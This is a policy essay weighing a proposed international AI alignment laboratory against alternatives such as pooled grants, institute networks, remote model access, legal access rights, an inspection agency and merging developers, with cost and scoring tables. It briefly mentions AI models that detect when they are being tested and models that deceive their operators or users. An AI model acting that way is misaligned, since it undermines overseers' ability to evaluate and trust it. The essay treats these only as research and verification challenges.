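CFG's public developer is the most expensive plan with a detailed budget. The International Center for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years. About €24.5 billion of that is for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, the connections between them, and their buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the rest.

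That is about €10.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The study considers joint EU borrowing, but says this would require an institute designed to pay for itself, which would add to the pressure to sell products.

Funders would also have to keep paying after three years. Petropoulos and colleagues expect AI chips to last about four years and say the first €35 billion couldn't sustain operations indefinitely.

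Abecassis and colleagues don't give a total budget for their partnership of bridge powers. They project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, assuming costs grow 1.9-fold a year. Other forecasts they cite for the same year range from $10 billion to hundreds of billions, so a government that joined couldn't know even roughly how much it was committing to spend.

A laboratory that only studied borrowed models would be far cheaper. Here is a rough estimate for one with 1,000 superchips (2,000 AI chips) and 400 staff, half of them researchers, mostly using CFG's prices:

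| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Chips, connections and buildings | €120 million |
| Staff, at CFG's €500,000 a year each | €600 million |
| Security and other running costs, at €50 million a year | €150 million |
| Energy | €8 million |
| **Total** | **About €880 million** |

The figure for security is a guess, and a site meant to resist a leading state could cost much more. Staff costs make up two-thirds of this budget, compared with a seventh of CFG's. If the facility spent €200,000 a year on each person, which is closer to what public laboratories pay, the total would fall to about €520 million.

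The facility would cost roughly €170–290 million a year, at most about a fifth of CERN's annual budget. A group of rich countries could easily afford that without borrowing or selling anything. One large country could also pay for it alone, so the main reasons for a joint facility would have to be benefits such as better access to models, trust and protection from changes of government.

| Design | What the price covers | Cost |
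|---|---|---|
| CFG's public developer | Three years of operation | €31.5 billion |
| Bridge-power partnership | One leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion |
| Bridge-power partnership | One leading cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion |
| Laboratory for borrowed models | Three years of operation | €0.5–0.9 billion |

### Who might join?

No government has promised money for such a laboratory. The joint statements that governments signed in late 2026 are the closest thing to a list of possible funders.

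*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories on 21 September. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

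A facility could supply some of that expertise, but the text doesn't commit anyone to joint research or a shared budget. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed when Stanciuc wrote.

Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November 2026, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta aren't on the list.

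The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of tests and other tools, with misalignment and loss of control among the risks to cover. Their plan is closer to alignment research than the September call was, but they intend to work through existing networks and don't mention a laboratory.

If these nine countries shared a budget of €300 million a year in proportion to the size of their economies, Japan would pay about €80 million, Britain €75 million, France €60 million, Canada €40 million and the Netherlands €25 million. Norway and Finland together would pay about €15 million, Bahrain less than €1 million and Sierra Leone around €150,000. ITER's formula, under which the host pays five shares and every other member pays one, would work badly because Sierra Leone would owe €23 million, the same as Japan.

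Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November, ministers said they would explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and between the two countries' AI institutes. Britain has a large safety institute and Norway has plenty of clean electricity, so they could make a useful start. But the statement creates no legal obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources.

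The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen also wants countries to test frontier models together, and was expected to invite Canada and Britain. She has already used "CERN for AI" to describe projects aimed at competitiveness, so supporters of an alignment facility would need to find out which kind of project she would pay for.

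### The United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A research laboratory wouldn't govern anyone, so the American government might treat it differently. But American companies make most of the models that the facility would want to borrow, and the government could discourage them from lending even when its export rules allowed it.

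China has been more willing to propose new institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that would emphasise development and helping poorer countries use AI. It could attract some of the countries that signed the September call, but it would do little for alignment unless it also got access to frontier models.

The United States and China seem unlikely to found a laboratory together soon (see the Brookings background guide *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, July 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of both the United States and China.

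A crisis could change their positions quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt two nuclear safety conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping each other respond to them. Officials could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects. Supporters of an alignment facility could prepare in the same way, by drafting its charter and access agreements before anyone is ready to sign them.

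American allies could also start without either country. They could study open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and sign access agreements directly with companies.

### Why would a company lend its model?

Many AI company employees want more cooperation. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. According to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

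According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. They agree on little beyond the statement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the laboratories design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

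None of this obliges their employers to lend a model. A company that lent one would risk a leak and bad publicity, and its engineers would have to spend time helping outsiders. A report of a serious fault could also make it easier to sue the company later, because the company couldn't claim that it hadn't known.

In return, the company would get free research on its model. If the facility compared several companies' checkpoints, each company would also learn from its competitors' models without seeing them. A good result from an independent laboratory might help the company win cautious customers, such as hospitals and governments.

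Car safety is an encouraging precedent. When Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme backed by governments and motoring groups, published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that its standards were too strict for any car to get four stars. Volvo got four stars that July, and other manufacturers soon began to compete for them. But an alignment facility can't buy an unfinished frontier model the way Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's permission.

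Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have enough reason to be careful because they face significant liability if their models cause harm. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, where a court can make the company pay, but much weaker for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than that. Liability also gives a company little reason to help make its competitors' models safer.

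The Paris Declaration suggests how far companies will go voluntarily. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company could keep that promise by continuing to give testers a few days with a nearly finished model. The companies may also prefer to organise something themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were considering a shared safety body in September, according to *AI Labs Weigh Safety Body; SoftBank Borrows $12B for OpenAI* (Robinson, 2026).

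Governments could give companies more reason to lend their models. They buy a lot of software, and could give preference in their contracts to companies that lend. They could also accept the facility's tests in place of some that regulators already require, and promise not to use its findings as evidence in lawsuits if the company fixes the fault promptly. That promise would need care, since it could also protect a company that had been reckless.

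The agreements could also take effect only when enough companies had signed. A company might be reluctant to expose its faults alone but willing to do so alongside its main competitors. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. For the facility, three of the five largest developers might be enough. A higher threshold would be fairer, but it would give each company more power to block the project by refusing to sign.

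### How much time would the facility need?

Even with money and AI models, a facility could slow alignment research at first, because experienced researchers would have to hire people, negotiate agreements and test equipment instead of running experiments. The model below illustrates how long the facility would need to make up for the lost research time, using assumed numbers rather than estimates from data.

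Suppose that without the facility, the field makes one unit of progress a year. Setting up the facility takes d years and diverts a share s of the field's effort. After that, the field progresses at m units a year. T is the number of years until further research would come too late to affect how companies build the most dangerous systems.

Without the facility, total progress is T. With it, total progress is:

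d(1 − s) + m(T − d)

The facility pays off if the second total is larger, which requires:

T > d × (1 + s ÷ (m − 1))

If set-up takes five years and diverts 10% of the research effort, and progress is then 50% faster, the facility will take six years from the start of set-up to make up for the lost work. If set-up takes two years, it will take only 2.4. If set-up takes nine years, as CERN took from proposal to results, it will take almost 11.

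The facility might also bring the deadline forward, for example by publishing a method that makes models more capable. If it does so by k years, the threshold becomes:

T > [d(m − 1 + s) + mk] ÷ (m − 1)

With a two-year set-up, a loss of just six months raises the threshold from 2.4 years to 3.9.

A 50% increase in the field's progress is a generous assumption. If the facility added 200 newcomers to the 600 existing researchers, and they were equally productive, progress would rise by a third. If it hired half of its 200 researchers from existing teams, progress would rise by only about 17%.

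| Set-up time | Progress after opening | Deadline brought forward | Time needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | None | 6 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 | None | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 6 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 | None | 3 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 6 months | 6 years |

If set-up takes two years and the facility doesn't affect the deadline, the field can lose at most 0.2 units, about ten weeks of ordinary progress. It would gain 3.8 units if there are ten years left and m is 1.5. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance of ten years could therefore support the facility even if they think two years is more likely. If the facility brought the deadline forward by six months, the field would lose more progress than it would from the whole set-up period, which is a good reason to be strict about publication and training runs.

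The model leaves out several important things:

- It treats alignment progress as a single quantity that grows steadily. AI agents may make research much faster in later years, which would favour a facility that was ready to use them, or they may do the work so cheaply that the facility adds little.
- It assumes that companies use the results. If they don't, a higher m changes nothing.
- It ignores what the same money and people could have achieved elsewhere.
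- It counts any extra progress as useful, even though half of a solution may not make a system half as safe.
- It has the facility open all at once.

The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. A team of ten could rent chips and start checking published results within months, while negotiations over closed models continued. Most of the delay would then affect only work that needs the restricted zone.

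## Would another arrangement do more with the same money?

Governments could spend the €170–290 million a year on other arrangements instead of a facility. Grants are the simplest, because researchers stay where they are and nobody has to agree on a site.

### Pooled grants

The UK's AI Security Institute started an international alignment fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia pay into it alongside charities and AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

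More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of the winners. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

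Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. One pays for five researchers in Germany to spend two years studying how models detect that they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Funding people where they already work eases the shortage of researchers, because an economist at Yale, for example, can join the field without moving.

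A funder with the facility's budget could run five to nine rounds of this size every year, which would pay for at least 300 projects. The institute thought only 101 proposals in its first round were worth a full application. Standards would probably fall unless the extra money attracted better applicants.

Grants don't provide deep access to closed models. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers cloud computing and credits for querying models, but no weights or unfinished checkpoints, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are among the funders.

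Grants are also easy to stop. In February the British government promised a second round for that summer. The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues against the institute becoming a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff.

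It is too early to judge the research, since the institute announced the winners less than a year ago. One project shows that a fund can pay for capabilities research by accident. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will want it whether or not it improves safety. A funder that wanted to review such findings before publication would have to make review a condition of each grant.

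### National institutes working together

Governments can also pool expertise without pooling money. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The members mostly work on how to test models, as the new name suggests.

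The members have run three joint tests. The latest and largest, from July 2025, examined AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the members divided the work. Singapore led a study of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and other members translated them and checked the results. Britain led a study of hacking ability.

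The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversations, some models had scored around 99%, though the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. The members also had two AI models judge the agents' behaviour. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. That should worry alignment researchers, who increasingly use AI models to score their experiments.

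In the hacking study, agents ran into software bugs in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated the agents' abilities. Mistakes like this are easier to find when several teams examine the same records. In July 2026 the members finished their first joint guidance for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on how to run automated tests of language models. They plan to cover agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

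This work is cheap and helps with knowing what to measure. But 20 months passed between the network's launch and its first guidance. Members still depend on their own arrangements with companies for access to models, and they don't develop training methods together. The United States didn't take part in the 2025 agent test. Its institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, said in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Members may find it hard to agree on anything that would embarrass an American company.

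### Studying models from a distance

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study open-weight models remotely, was much cheaper than a laboratory. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to establish it. The proposed international facility would spend that much in less than three weeks. NDIF gets its computing power from a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

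Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a model detects a lie. She writes a short program that feeds the model a false sentence, changes the activations in one layer and records how the answer changes. The software package NNsight turns her program into a list of operations, which a server carries out while running the model. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that separating the experiment from the running model lets many users share the same chips and copy of the model.

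The largest model advertised in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Kimi K3 is seven times larger. More money would let NDIF offer newer open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones. People may also need help using the service. According to *NDIF*, a description of its tools, most studies of models' internals still use small models because of the cost of computing.

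Money wouldn't give NDIF's users access to closed models. In *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, NDIF's developers describe NNsight as a way to probe a large model without taking custody of the weights, but so far companies have had little reason to install something similar on their own servers.

### A legal right of access

The British institute's voluntary access to new AI models proved fragile in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The American government reversed its position in October, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days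 and point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

Chatham House argues that CERN's treaty gives it more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. That protection wouldn't have helped here, because the White House pressured the companies, not the institute. A facility that borrowed the same models could have lost them just as quickly.

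European law goes further than British law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to check that its developer is complying with the law or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access beyond the public interface, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers belong to the Commission, so a professor who wants to study deception in a closed model has no right to see its weights. A facility would have no such right either, unless the Commission appointed its staff as experts.

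Researchers in the United States have no comparable right. In October the president's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, but a company can do that without letting anyone examine the model.

The EU already has a right of access for researchers who study social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for private data from the largest platforms and search engines. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and have said who funds them. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

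A similar law for AI could require each frontier developer to give 20 approved teams a year remote use of a model's weights for three months. Five developers would have to support 100 projects a year and couldn't choose the researchers. Approved teams would still need salaries and some computing power, so the law would work best alongside grants. Parliament would also have to say whether the right of access covered unfinished checkpoints. Without access to them, researchers could study finished models but not try new ways of training them.

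Jurisdiction would be harder to settle. Most frontier developers are American, and a British law would have most force over models that companies want to sell in Britain. If Britain had required access in September, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. It could have avoided the conflict by delaying the model's release in Britain, and British customers might then have blamed their own government. The EU is a bigger market, so a company would lose more by withholding a model there.

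Governments can sometimes get access by agreement. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes plans for a British laboratory to study biological risks from AI. OpenAI has promised the laboratory £100 million in computing power and model credits, plus access to relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in similar help. The companies may find this laboratory easier to support than one for alignment, since it will mostly examine what other people might do with their models rather than how the companies trained them.

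### Inspectors before researchers

All these alternatives would produce more research or better tests. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Centre for AI Safety, thinks governments should first agree on red lines, meaning things no AI system or developer may do, and then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

Segerie begins by arguing that anyone who expects a catastrophe within months or a few years should try to stop the most dangerous activity now. A facility that needed more than two years just to make up for lost research would not help if the catastrophe came within months.

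He also thinks that enforcement is scarcer than research. In a discussion of safety standards at Anthropic in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, he wrote that he would accept a published standard with outside verification, but that "the bottleneck is political will." OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports this view, but Anthropic's work on blackmail is evidence against it, because the company used the results without an inspector forcing it to.

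Segerie believes red lines are politically realistic. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have endorsed a global call that he helped draft, published in French as *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also called for international oversight. But endorsing red lines in general is much easier than accepting a particular one, and the joint declarations of 2026 committed nobody to an inspection agency.

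He thinks the technical details can come later. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold, and countries agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol limited particular chemicals. Red lines would then need inspectors, because countries won't respect a rule if they can't tell whether their rivals are following it.

Some rules need methods that nobody has yet. Officials could enforce the Montreal Protocol by counting tonnes of chemicals. An AI inspector can count chips, and perhaps calculations, but no test can show that a model won't deceive its operators, and testing is even harder when models recognise that they are being tested. Even rules about visible behaviour are hard to write. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, because what counts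 as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. It also questions whether developers could technically comply with some red lines.

The IAEA had to improve its methods after a failure. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which they discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then began wiping surfaces in nuclear plants and sending the samples to specialised laboratories, which can detect tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. So an agency can start with imperfect methods, as Segerie wants, but it needs scientists to develop better ones. In a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, he accepts that verification is difficult and argues that an agency able to inspect companies would already help tremendously.

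In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments could build such an agency from existing institutions. The national institutes would first test frontier models and agree on safeguards, then monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. For example, auditors could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

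Belfield proposes giving countries a reason to join by letting only those with certified rules import advanced AI chips. This could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the scheme assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. Belfield says that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the scheme.

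An inspection agency could give alignment researchers more time by holding back dangerous training runs, but it wouldn't tell them how to use that time. Some funders want to prepare smaller countries for inspection work. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for example, the Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million for projects on subjects including how such countries could act as neutral verifiers.

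### Merging the developers

Belfield and Brundage would go further and bring frontier development itself into a joint project. The Future of Life Institute's plan for one training facility alongside an inspection agency was also Belfield's. His 2024 paper proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well, then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end.

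Belfield expects a joint project to be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. He also thinks the cost will leave few alternatives. By 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in prior investment. Governments therefore couldn't pay for a merger with the facility's budget. They would have to take over or combine spending that companies have already planned.

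Brundage also argues on moral grounds that because everyone is exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, the people who build it should be accountable to everyone and share the benefits. He wants to bring together safety and security engineers, the best of whom may not currently work on the most advanced project.

A merger would solve several problems that a safety laboratory has:

- Its safety researchers wouldn't have to borrow models or negotiate for checkpoints.
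- They would work beside the people who train the models, so their methods would be easier to put into use.
- The project would replace competitors, where a new public developer would add one.

It could also slow down without being overtaken. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team whose lead is as large as the enmity between the teams can take full safety precautions. Brundage adds that with a large enough lead, a small project couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely.

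The same lead would give the project's leaders extraordinary power. Brundage's worst cases include someone illicitly taking control of the project and possibly, through it, the world. He wants the public to know who can see the project's secrets and, separately, who can change the AI's goals. He also wants strong protection for whistleblowers and a way to replace the leaders. The US National Security Agency might test the project's defences, but he worries that the project could then come under the security services' control, or appear to.

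These safeguards would have to work without competitors as a check. Today, if one company's model deceives its users, those users can switch to another, and researchers can compare the two. Worried employees can resign and join a rival, as Jan Leike did. After a merger, a mistake in the one approved training method could affect every frontier model.

A partnership led by the United States would also depend heavily on one government. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If allies had merged their AI companies into an American-led project, they would have had no alternative.

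Segerie says he would support a merger combined with a pause, but doesn't expect one, because the companies' leaders have too much ego. He thinks even Mistral, a French developer far behind the frontier, would resist joining.

### Scoring the options

Governments could combine several of these options. With €200 million a year, they could spend about €31 million on an annual grant round the size of the Alignment Project's and €40 million on remote access to the newest open-weight models. That would leave almost €130 million for national institutes and research on verification. They would still need a law or an agreement with a frontier developer to be sure of getting an unfinished checkpoint, but so would the facility.

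The scores below are rough judgements from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In the last column, 5 means the least risk of making AI more capable. Adding up each row would be misleading, since a government that expects dangerous AI within two years should care much more about speed than one that expects it in fifteen. The scores for the legal right and the inspection agency assume that governments manage to pass strong rules.

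| Option | Access to models | Speed | Security | Independence | Avoiding capabilities gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint facility with borrowed models | 3: potentially deep, if companies sign | 2: about two years for open models, longer for closed ones | 3: an attractive target if it holds weights | 4: many governments pay, but companies can withdraw models | 4: trains no frontier models, though some findings would help developers |
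| Pooled grants | 2: queries and open-weight models | 4: first awards seven months after launch | 5: funders hold no closed weights | 3: OpenAI supplied a fifth of the money | 3: many teams publish separately |
| Network of institutes | 2: each member needs its own agreements | 3: already testing, but slow to agree on guidance | 4: members mostly share methods | 3: national interests affect what they can agree on | 4: better testing methods can also help users get more from a model |
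| Remote infrastructure | 3: full internals, but only of open-weight models | 5: already running | 5: the weights are public anyway | 4: developers can't block studies, but choose which weights to release | 4: the tools are open to people improving models too |
| Legal right of access | 5: companies can't refuse approved researchers | 2: needs legislation and may face court challenges | 3: more outsiders use sensitive systems | 5: a regulator chooses the researchers | 4: researchers may learn and spread training methods |
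| Inspection agency | 3: strong for inspectors, little for other researchers | 1: needs agreement between rival powers | 3: inspectors see sensitive sites | 4: answers to many states, though the strongest would press it | 5: builds no models and could enforce limits |
| Merger of developers | 5: owns the frontier models | 1: companies and governments must give up control | 3: strong defences, but one theft could expose everything | 1: no competitor is left to check its work | 1: exists to build more powerful AI |
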